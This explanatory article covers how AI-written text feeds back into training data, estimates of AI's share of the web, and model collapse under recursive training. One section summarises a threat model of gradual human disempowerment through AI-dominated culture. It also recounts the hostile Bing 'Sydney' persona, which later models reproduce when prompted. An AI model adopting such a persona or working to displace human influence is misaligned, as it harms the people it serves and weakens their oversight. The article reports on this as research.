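# Training AI on a culture already shaped by AI, and what happens to human baselines

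## From AI output to culture to training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it copied from the public web. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people had written most of that material. Since then, similar programs have drafted, polished and translated a share of what people publish. People quote this text and, to some degree, have begun to write and talk like it. The next collection of training data includes both the AI-assisted text and the human language it has influenced. Recursive training means repeatedly training new models on data that includes the output of earlier ones.

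AI-shaped culture is the text, images, speech and habits that AI wrote, edited, selected or influenced. One worry about recursive training is that models may grow narrower or more lopsided. Another is that people may be unable to tell what has changed, because the record they would check against has changed too. These worries explain the interest in a human baseline, which is a record or a group of people independent of AI influence. Researchers can measure change against it, and developers can tie a model to it. Cultures also change without AI. Cultural drift is the general term for gradual change in what a culture says, makes and prefers, whatever the cause.

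### What a model learns from text

During training, a network with billions of adjustable numbers receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the real next token, which was hidden from the network, and adjusts the numbers to make that token slightly more probable. The procedure is designed to make $-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$ small on average. After trillions of adjustments, the probabilities roughly match how often each continuation follows in the training text. Together they form a probability distribution over text.

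A model completing the sentence "The inspectors will ___ the causes of the fire" might give "examine" a probability of 60%, "explore" 30%, "probe" 9% and "anatomise" 1% (the numbers are invented for illustration). "Anatomise" is in the tail of the distribution, which contains the possible but rare continuations. Dialect words, minority opinions, odd plots and little-known facts are also in the tail. Together they make up much of a culture's variety, even though each one contributes very little.

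The program writes by sampling. It draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An operator can adjust the sampling with a setting called temperature, $T$, which replaces each probability $p_i$ with $p_i^{1/T}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ "examine" rises to 79% and "anatomise" falls from 1% to about 0.02%. At $T = 2$ "examine" falls to 45% and "anatomise" rises to 6%. A low temperature can therefore make the text that reaches the public much less varied than what the model learned.

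Developers then tune the model on preferences. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how human evaluators compare or rank answers, and how further training shifts the model towards the kind they favoured. A model can also supply the preferences. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* explains that in Constitutional AI, a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise its own outputs and to generate the preference data.

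Tuning makes answers more dependable and also more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reviews studies in which tuned models varied less than untuned ones, both across different prompts and across repeated answers to the same prompt. It also reports that raising the temperature cannot recover the lost diversity. The formula above suggests one reason, which is that temperature changes the gaps between probabilities but not their order. If tuning has made "delve into" more probable than "examine", no temperature setting will make "examine" the more probable of the two.

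Tuning can also give a model a habit that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' goblin metaphors to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors with creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly eighty times as many per response as all other settings. The remaining third appeared in those other settings because a feedback loop during training had spread the habit. None of this required the public web. OpenAI's employees noticed the habit because goblins are conspicuous, and they might well have missed a mild excess of some ordinary adjective.

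### One word around the loop

"Delve" is a convenient word to trace because ChatGPT used it far more than scientists did. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers several possible causes, including the choice of algorithm, evaluators' ratings and settings such as temperature, but finds no easy way to determine how much each contributed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises later work as pointing to human feedback rather than the architecture or the original training text. If that is right, evaluators may have given slightly higher ratings to answers containing "delve".

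A scientist now asks the tuned model to tidy an abstract, sees nothing wrong with the result and publishes it with "delve" intact. Other scientists read this abstract and many like it, and some start to use the word, even in conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in the conversational use of most words that AI overuses. Crawlers, programs that follow links and download pages, copy the abstracts, along with blog posts and transcribed speech by people who read them. Developers discard duplicates and junk and train the next model on the rest. "Delve" appears more often in this data than in the previous model's, so the new model starts out more likely to use it, even before evaluators rate its answers.

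In practice, every stage of the loop filters text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) lists human choice among drafts, then automated ranking, moderation, testing and curation, any of which can make a word less common as well as more common. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" became markedly less frequent in the abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT favours it, while "significant", another word ChatGPT favours, kept rising. Researchers had apparently learned to choose among outputs or edit them. People correct what they notice, so subtle biases in word choice probably spread further through the loop than obvious ones. Readers' irritation may therefore not be enough to keep the language in balance.

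Some of the narrowing happens without retraining. The News Minute's *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation* describes an experiment in which Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected an image generator to a captioning program, so that each one's output became the other's input. An image of a prime minister poring over strategy documents eventually became one of an empty room with fancy furniture. The images drifted towards cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes even with varied starting prompts and extra randomness. The article acknowledges that captions lose detail even when people write them, so part of the effect comes from converting between images and text. Still, a chain of AI tools can make material generic before a later model trains on it.

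### The direct route and the indirect route

Machine influence reaches the next model in two ways. It arrives directly when a crawler picks up text that a model wrote, and indirectly when a person writes unaided after AI has changed how they write or think. To use invented numbers again, suppose people use a word 10 times per million words and a model uses it 40 times. If the model writes 30% of new text, the next training set contains the word 19 times per million. If people's own usage also moves a tenth of the way towards the model's, to 13, that figure rises to about 21.

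A perfect filter for machine text would bring the count down only to 13, because the remaining excess comes from people writing their own sentences. No AI detector (a classifier that estimates whether a model wrote or edited a text) could correctly flag those sentences. Better filtering, labelling and watermarking therefore address only the direct route, while contamination includes both AI-made and AI-influenced material in data meant to represent people.

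Much writing is part human and part AI, since a person may prompt a model, then cut, rephrase and approve its output. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, thought it inevitable that future models would train on mixed human and machine content, and cited an estimate that many supposedly human texts on crowd-work platforms already had machine help. The strength of this feedback will vary from place to place. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a study of the Hakka language, describes the feedback as depending on what goes into new language resources, how much models influence that content, and what chances people have to express themselves independently. Human correction or wider data collection could interrupt the feedback. Each of these factors matters more for a language with few writers, because a small amount of normalised teaching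 material can outweigh what its speakers publish.

### Could the loop weaken human influence over culture?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken the link between culture and human welfare. It treats beliefs, practices and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant needed people to carry it. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels spread partly because it helped the people who adopted it. Harmful ideologies spread too, but the damage was limited because an ideology that ruined its community lost the people who carried it. This safeguard was weak, as the history of ideologies shows, but it kept culture loosely tied to human welfare. The printing press and the camera left it in place because people still had to read, watch and pass things on.

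AI can take over those roles too. Once models write, select, summarise and even consume a large part of culture, a variant can succeed because models reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. Training models on AI-made material then reinforces whatever succeeded. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the process to speed up, leaving societies less time to develop resistance to manipulative or destructive ideas.

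One example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their exchanges with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the coverage entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting now bring out similar behaviour in unrelated systems such as Llama 3.1 405B. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the account doesn't measure how much the Bing transcripts influenced later models, and unstable talking machines were common in fiction long before 2023. Vendors also modify their products to suppress the behaviour, so human selection still plays a role.

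The paper describes a weaker and a stronger outcome. In the weaker, relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but matters less and less, which the paper compares to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. In the stronger, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer follow the culture around them, or it leads them to serve ends that are not their own. The stronger outcome requires AI to replace people as both makers and audience of culture, a far larger change than the spread of words like "delve". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted technical progress. The weaker outcome requires only that people keep accepting defaults.

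*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) treats a narrower version of the worry mathematically. One model and $N-1$ users all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements and tells the model what they believe. The model pools these beliefs, trusting each user to degree $\lambda_1$, and broadcasts the result, which each user trusts to degree $\lambda_2$. Users mistakenly treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions. They count those opinions twice, report them with more confidence, and get them back again. Qiu, He and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth when $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1$, and that above this threshold the estimates almost surely never do. With 100 users, trust levels just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold.

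That threshold may be harder to cross than it looks because, according to the paper, people discount a source more heavily as the crowd behind it grows. The users in its model also never talk to one another. The theorem concerns a quantity with a true value, which a taste for certain words lacks, so only the result about growing confidence and entrenchment applies to style.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in about 838,000 conversations from a site that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches to a new model version. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed down, but only two reached statistical significance. They call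 this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occur. A new version may behave differently and draw different questions, even if it learned nothing from the people who used the old one.

Brinkmann and colleagues cover much of the same ground as *Gradual Disempowerment* and leave open whether the influence is good or bad. They examine how machines alter variation (which ideas exist), transmission (how ideas pass between people) and selection (which ideas people keep). Their best example is the game of Go. The quality of professional play barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also began to invent moves unlike either the program's or those of earlier players. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports that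 people can understand, pass on and preserve strategies that machines found, if those strategies are learnable and visibly better. Machine influence widened human practice in both cases, though both involve tasks where success is easy to see.

It is not even settled whether AI will speed up or slow down cultural change overall. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects it to accelerate, while *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises the possibility that models will conserve present norms and biases, reproduce them worldwide and so shape the data for later models. Both could happen at once if fashions change faster but stay within a range that hardly changes.

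### Three jobs for a human baseline

Developers use a baseline for anchoring, which means they include human text in training so that the model still assigns some probability to rare words, views and facts. This text must be plentiful and varied, but for many purposes it can be old.

Measuring change requires a dated record that is comparable with what people produce now, and a way to separate AI's effect from the drift that would have happened anyway. *Technohybridism* (2026) treats machine text as one new input among the many that already change a language, and takes on this separation as part of its task. A web archive from 2021 shows how people wrote then, but not how they would write today if nobody had built ChatGPT. Brinkmann and colleagues add that tools have always shaped culture, which also makes the baseline hard to choose.

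Judging whether a change is welcome requires people. An archive of Go games can show that play changed after 2016, but the change counts as an improvement only because the rules of Go determine who wins. Culture has no such score, and the people judging it are part of it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many cultures through most of history. People asked in 2021 and people asked in 2031 might sincerely give opposite verdicts on the same change.

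A source can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. The 2021 archive can anchor a model and serve as a baseline for measuring change, but it contains no opinions on anything that came later. A few hundred people who avoid AI could help measure its effect on everyone else, but they would never write enough to train a large model. The evaluators who rate chatbot answers today are entitled to judge, but if their taste already follows the models, their ratings are no longer an independent check. Qiu and colleagues criticize current tuning methods for treating those ratings as though nothing could influence them.

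## How much of the web AI now writes

The strength of the direct route depends on how much AI text a crawler finds. Three large-scale estimates published in 2026 range from 10% to 35%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each team counted, but part of it has no good explanation yet.

### Three counts of the web

Two of the teams used Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has regularly copied part of the public web since 2008. Many developers start from it when building a training set. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in the last crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, up from about 2% in December 2021. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025,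 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 web crawls for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Their detector flagged 10% of the pages from the July 2026 crawl as written with AI. Many pages in that sample are older than ChatGPT, and among pages published after its release the share was over a third.

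*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new material. The researchers sampled web addresses from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine in 33 monthly batches from August 2022 to May 2025 and retrieved the oldest saved copy of each. They kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran each page's longest paragraph through an AI-text detector. The detector classed about 35% of the pages from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

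| Study | What it counted | Latest share | Corrected for detector error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages, all languages, at least 500 characters of main text | 23.6% (August 2026) | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages | 10% (July 2026) | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% (July 2026) | No |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | 35% (mid-2025) | No |

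The share of all web pages that contain AI text lags behind the share of new pages that do. Suppose that new pages replace a quarter of the web each year, and that 40% of new pages and 10% of all pages contain AI text. The overall share then rises by 0.25 × (40 − 10), or 7.5 points, in a year. It keeps rising, more slowly each year, even if the share among new pages stays at 40%.

Visokay and colleagues cite research by the company Graphite, which found that AI's share of new English articles levelled off at nearly half between early 2025 and early 2026. A flat share among new pages should slow the rise in AI's share of all pages, yet they estimate that this rise sped up. Both findings could be right, since articles are only one kind of page and site owners can rewrite old pages with AI.

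The two 35% figures also agree less closely than they seem to, because one covers pages that were new around spring 2025 and the other covers everything dated between late 2022 and July 2026. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and these are not a random subset. If the detector flagged 35% of all newer pages and 1% of older ones, an overall rate of 10% would mean that about a quarter of the sample postdates ChatGPT. If newer pages make up more than that, the undated ones contain less AI text than the dated ones.

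### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

An AI detector can flag human text (a false positive) or miss AI text (a false negative). Suppose a fraction $p$ of pages contains AI text. The detector catches a fraction $s$ of those pages, called its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the human ones. The share of all pages that it flags is then

$$q = ps + (1-p)f, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

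With $f$ = 4.5% and $s$ = 72%, a flag rate of 5% means less than 1% of pages contain AI text, while a flag rate of 27% means 33% do. The correction lowers small flag rates and raises large ones, so the corrected rise is steeper than the raw one.

It is hard to find $f$ and $s$ for ordinary web pages because nobody has a large sample of them labelled with their true authors. To estimate the false-positive rate, Visokay and colleagues used the 30 crawls from before 2022, when language models had written so little of the web that almost every flag must be a mistake. Counting that small amount of AI text as human slightly lowers the final estimate. Their main detector was Open Pangram, a free model that the detection company Pangram trained on labelled examples. They had set its threshold to flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark of texts of known origin. On the old web pages, it flagged 4.5%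 of those in English and 28.5% of those mixing English with another language. The mistakes clustered within sites, so page templates may have triggered them.

As a check, the team ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This is good evidence that those 1,593 were false positives, although the same company makes both detectors.

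To measure false negatives, the team again used benchmarks of text known to involve AI. Open Pangram detected 72% of the AI-written English texts in one large collection and 94% of the texts in another that people had written together with a model. In languages other than English it detected only 36%, and those samples came from 2023 models. The team excluded one benchmark because it overlapped with the detector's training data. Including it would have raised the measured sensitivity for wholly AI-written English text from about 73% to 90% and lowered the final estimate by roughly a fifth.

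A Bayesian model then estimated the error rates and the share of AI text together for groups of pages defined by language, length, domain ending and links from other sites. Weighting each group by its size in the crawl gave an overall AI share of 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4% (if the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range).

That interval is much narrower than the real uncertainty. The old crawls give the false-positive rate only up to the end of 2021. If flags increase after that, the flags alone cannot show whether AI is writing more pages or the detector is mistaking more human pages for AI. The main model assumes that the error rates shifted once after 2021 and then stayed constant. Variants of the model that kept this assumption gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data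 much worse. In a small pilot, the team instead let the false-positive rate drift from crawl to crawl, and the estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

People who pick up AI's phrasing could cause this kind of drift. Detectors may wrongly flag their unaided writing more often than they flagged human writing from 2021, and a correction based on 2021 would then count some of it as AI text. AI's influence on how people write would therefore inflate estimates of how much text AI generates.

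Visokay and colleagues also ran an unrelated detector, Binoculars, on English pages. It scores how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. On real web pages it was close to uninformative, flagging only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The estimate therefore depends mostly on one detector, and the other two teams also used Pangram's products. The company gave free use of its software to Dolezal and colleagues and to Visokay and colleagues, who both state that it had no say in their research. Still, a flaw common to its products would affect every number in the table.

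Dolezal and colleagues compared four detectors before choosing one, and Pangram's made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. But they used 20 AI and 20 human texts in each length range, and a detector that is wrong one time in ten would still get 20 out of 20 right about once in eight tries.

### The gap that remains

Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote 32.8% of English-only web pages in August 2026. Bestvater and colleagues found 10% in the same archive one month earlier, using the same free detector.

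Language cannot explain the difference, because both numbers are for English. Detector error could explain only part of it. Pew Research Center reports that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Even if the detector missed half of all AI text in 2026, the formula above would raise the 10% estimate only to about 18%.

How the pages were prepared probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text, without menus and other surroundings, and dropped any page with fewer than 500 characters left, which removed about two-fifths of all captures. They calculate that without these steps their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They write that this range "brackets" the 10%, but 10% is below it. Pew Research Center also chose its cut-off to match a commercial detector that flags very few old pages, which may explain some of the remaining difference.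 Until someone runs both procedures on the same pages, it is safer to treat 10% as an estimate of how much of everything on the English web looks like AI text, and 33% as an estimate of how much of its longer prose involved AI.

### Where the AI text is

All the measurements show that AI text is unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. In the top tier, about 900 domains including those of Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the bottom tier, which holds nine-tenths of all domains and includes small firms, clubs and personal sites, 27.5% did. Adjusting for language, page length and domain ending hardly changes the gap. The two least-linked tiers account for 79% of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021.

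This also affects the 35% figure for new pages. According to Visokay and colleagues, Dolezal's team sampled one address per site, which gives a small shop as much weight as a national newspaper and so over-represents the part of the web with the most AI text. The pattern is similar among newspapers. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American papers in summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly at small local outlets.

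The share of AI text varies even more by domain ending. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 9.4% of .com pages in their samples from 2026, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The last two figures rest on very few flagged pages (around 16 of 1,571 for .edu and 5 of 669 for .gov) and are barely above the rates from before ChatGPT, which were mostly around half a percent. Using their correction and a stricter choice of pages, Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% for .com and about 6% for both .edu and .gov. Both studies rank the domain endings in the same order, but on the second estimate American universities and government bodies have clearly begun to publish AI text.

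The estimate for pages with no English is 17.0%, about half the English figure, and it is the least reliable number in the study. Different versions of the model give estimates from 13% to 18%. The estimate also pools every language other than English, including many with no labelled test data, so it provides no information about a small language such as Hakka.

### What the new text is like

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about AI text on the web. For each belief they computed a monthly measure, such as the average similarity between pages, and checked whether it rose or fell with that month's share of AI text.

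Two of the six held up. As the AI share rose, pages became more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more of them had a positive tone (0.56). Any two things that both rose between 2022 and 2025 will correlate, so the comparison between AI and human pages is more convincing. AI pages were a third more similar to each other than human pages were, at 0.070 against 0.053 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Both scores are low because two random web pages seldom share a subject. AI pages also scored about twice as high for positive tone, according to a classifier trained on Twitter posts. Some of this may reflect who uses AI. If shops and agencies use it more than other publishers do, AI pages will be more similar and positive partly because more of them are advertisements.

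The study found no support for the other four beliefs: that pages carry fewer outside links, that they are longer and emptier, that individual style is disappearing, and that factual errors are multiplying. Because the data covered so few months, a correlation had to exceed about 0.34 to count as significant. The correlation for style was 0.24, in the expected direction, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss of variety. It is also unclear what the test measured. The paper describes it in one place as a comparison of learned representations of style and in another as the overlap of three-letter sequences, which would depend heavily on subject matter. Of the Americans surveyed for the study, 83% believed that individual styles were giving way to a uniform voice.

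The test of factual accuracy covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or seven or eight a month. A language model extracted up to five claims from each page, and 50 paid annotators each checked the claims from five pages, with some pages assigned twice. If the share of false claims had risen from 10% to 15%, a typical month's sample would have gone from about three or four false claims to five or six, which is hard to tell from chance. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether AI has damaged the web's accuracy.

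The average style of writing can change even if its variety does not. Bestvater and colleagues counted features common in AI writing on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. Use of a list of typical AI words, including "delve", also doubled, but almost all of that increase came before mid-2024. Writers may have begun to avoid such words, as Geng and Trotta found for "delve", or newer models may use different ones.

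### From the web to a training set

None of these percentages measures the share of AI text in any model's training data, because developers select, clean and weight what they crawl, and each step can change that share.

Developers can lower the share of AI text in their training data by including older crawls. By the estimates of Visokay and colleagues, an equal mix of the December 2021 and August 2026 crawls would contain AI text on about 13% of its pages. Developers can also favour well-linked sites, but the shares in the six tiers range from 11.6% to 27.5%, so no weighting of the tiers in the August 2026 crawl can bring the share below 11.6%. To get lower, a developer has to pick individual sites or pages within the tiers, for instance with an AI detector. Ordinary quality filters could raise or lower the share. They remove spam, much of which AI may now write, but a filter that rewards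 clean and fluent prose could let AI text through more readily than a person's clumsy draft.

The studies also measure AI's share of pages, not its share of the words that models learn from. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30% of long pages and 15% of short ones, so pages with AI text probably hold a larger share of the web's words than of its pages. But a page counts in full even if AI only edited it. Nobody can convert the share of pages into a share of words without knowing how much of each page is AI's work.

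Common Crawl misses text behind logins, in apps and on sites that block it, which includes much of social media. Several AI companies run their own crawlers, which many publishers now try to block. If newspapers block crawlers more often than small local businesses do, a larger share of the remaining text will come from the kinds of site that use the most AI text.

Dolezal and colleagues expect the effect mainly in pre-training, the initial training on crawled text, because later tuning mostly uses data that developers generate or collect for that purpose. They also consider it an open question whether a model is harmed only by output from its own lineage or by any mixture of models' output, which is what the web contains.

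The laboratories behind the leading commercial models could settle much of this, but they publish too little about their training sets. Outsiders do not know how much each crawl contributed, what the filters removed, how often the model was trained on each source, or how much AI text remained. The laboratories may not know precisely how much AI text remained either, since their detectors would make the same errors on the same pages.

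## How variety shrinks when models learn from models

A model trained on another model's output can lose variety even if nobody filters that output and the training works well. In this process, called variance loss, the range of outputs shrinks from one round to the next, and rare items disappear first. Most experiments on variance loss use replacement, where each round's synthetic data replaces the old data, so only the first model is trained on data from people.

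### Three sources of error

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known account of this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They call it model collapse, a name other researchers now use for several different things. In the 2024 account, a model first loses the tails of the distribution. Later it converges on output that bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less.

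They attribute this to three kinds of error. Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples, which can miss things their source could have produced. Functional expressivity error comes from limited capacity. A model that can represent only one hump will misdescribe data with two, however much data it gets. Functional approximation error comes from imperfect learning, such as biases in the training procedure. These errors can compound. A model may give too much probability to something absent from its training data, and its successor then learns from the mistake as if it were ordinary data.

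Finite samples alone are enough to lose rare items. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model produces a certain proverb with probability 0.001 and that developers draw 1,000 samples from it. The probability that all of them miss the proverb is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

A successor that copied the frequencies in its data exactly would give the missing proverb a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain could bring it back. The proverb might instead appear three times and start the next round with a probability of 0.003. Its frequency keeps changing at random until the proverb disappears or, very rarely, is the only item left. Shumailov and colleagues prove that such a chain must eventually repeat one item for ever. Real networks never give a token a probability of exactly zero, but they can make it so improbable that nobody will see it.

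### How long forgetting takes

That end may be very far away. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly a chain forgets a word when every round uses the same number of samples. If the word occurs $c$ times in the original data, it survives $k$ rounds with a probability of at least

$$1 - e^{-c\,g_k}, \quad\text{where } g_1 = 1 \text{ and } g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}.$$

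Their simulations came out close to this bound. It gives the following chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

A word that occurs ten times as often as another lasts through roughly ten times as many rounds of training. In a training set of trillions of tokens, even a one-in-a-billion word occurs thousands of times, so it would take a great many rounds to disappear by chance. The material at risk is whatever occurs only a handful of times, such as a village's own name for a plant or the only surviving account of a strike.

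Larger samples slow the process further. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) analyze a chain of models in which each estimates the average of data generated by the previous one. If the data has variance 1 and every round uses $n$ samples, the expected squared error after $T$ rounds is $T/n$, which grows without limit. If the sample size starts at $n$ and doubles each round, the error never exceeds $2/n$. They show that the sample size must grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded.

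### Trimming speeds up the loss

Variety disappears much faster when someone favours typical outputs. As a second illustration, suppose that the formality of texts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). In each round, an editor discards the most extreme 5% of texts and a new model fits a normal distribution to the rest. The share of the variance that remains after one round is

$$1 - \frac{2a\,\varphi(a)}{0.95} \approx 0.76,$$

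where $a = 1.96$ marks the edge of the central 95% and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. After five rounds, $0.76^5$, or about 25%, remains. The standard deviation has halved. Texts that lay more than two of the original standard deviations from the average used to make up 1 in 22, and they now make up about 1 in 15,000. Without the editor, and with 1,000 samples a round, the variance would typically take nearly 1,400 rounds to fall that far.

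Sampling at a low temperature trims away unusual outputs, and so does a person who picks the best-looking of several pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on image generators. The researchers trained a model on handwritten digits, trained another from scratch on its output, and repeated the process. When they sampled without trimming, the digits were illegible by the tenth round. When they sampled closer to the typical digit, the digits stayed realistic but converged towards a single version of each numeral. Checking only whether the pictures looked like digits would have missed this loss of variety.

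### The first language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues experimented on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on these continuations. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

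The researchers scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m started at 115, and training on the real articles brought it down to 34. Later models trained on generated text did worse. The paper gives the deterioration as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means an increase of that size, since perplexity was already 34 before any training on generated text. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

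The later models wrote more text to which the first model gave a high probability. They also wrote some text that the first model would never have produced. After a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The models were producing less of the rare text in the real distribution and more errors. A simple count of distinct phrases can overstate variety because it includes these errors.

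The team generated text by beam search, which severely reduces variety because it keeps only the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the best one, without any random draw. Their theorems, however, concern random samples. The results therefore cannot separate the damage done by repeated training from the damage done by always choosing the likeliest text. To test whether repetitive phrases caused the damage, the team penalised repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

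### Fewer sentence structures, similar range of meaning

It is hard to tell from perplexity which kind of variety a model has lost. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety in words, grammar and meaning separately. They ran six rounds of replacement with OPT-350M, a larger relative of OPT-125m, on three English tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories.

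In the stories, sentence structure lost the most variety with repeated training. On a scale where higher scores mean more varied structures, human stories scored 4.84, the first model's 4.23 and the sixth model's 1.96. Variety of meaning hardly changed, at 43.7 for people, 41.4 for the first model and 42.5 for the sixth. The models still wrote about different things, but their sentences fitted together less well, and a jumble of unrelated sentences can also score as varied in meaning.

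Vocabulary followed a different pattern, with most of the loss in the first round. Distinct words made up 2.23% of the words in human stories, 0.84% in the first model's stories and 0.61% in the sixth's, so more than four-fifths of the drop came with the first model. That model trained only on human stories, so its small size and sampling settings must have caused the first drop. A single pass through a model can therefore remove more vocabulary than several further rounds of training.

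The results also varied by task. For scientific abstracts, grammatical variety rose above the human level by the third round before falling below it. Real abstracts in that collection often link to code or data, and after a few rounds the models exaggerated this feature by writing strings of such links.

Guo and colleagues then added a quality filter that discarded the fifth of stories in each round that scored lowest for grammatical acceptability. The filter made the decline in variety much steeper, probably because common, less inventive sentences score higher. Developers also filter web text for quality, so cleaning the data may reduce its variety further.

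### When the random numbers repeat

Some of the fastest losses of variety come from a software setting. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose the next token, vLLM draws a random number $q_v$ for every token $v$ and picks the token with the largest ratio $p_v/q_v$, where $p_v$ is the token's probability. With fresh random numbers, this method picks token $v$ with probability exactly $p_v$.

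In the earlier sentence about the inspectors, "examine" had a probability of 60%, "explore" 30%, "probe" 9% and "anatomise" 1%. If their random numbers are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, dividing each probability by its random number gives 0.5, 0.33, 0.9 and 0.01, so "probe" wins. Researchers often fix the seed, the value from which a program generates its random numbers, so that others can repeat an experiment. If they give vLLM one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same position, and "probe" wins there in many unrelated texts. The next model then gives "probe" a higher probability, and if the next round reuses the seed, "probe" wins by a wider margin.

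Liu and Han ran this loop on StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. When they reused one random seed throughout, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. With a new seed each round it ended at about 0.95, and with a separate seed for each text it stayed above 0.99. Reusing the seed also had a lasting effect on the model. When the researchers switched the third-round model to separate seeds, 46% of its texts still opened with the phrase that had previously filled all of them.

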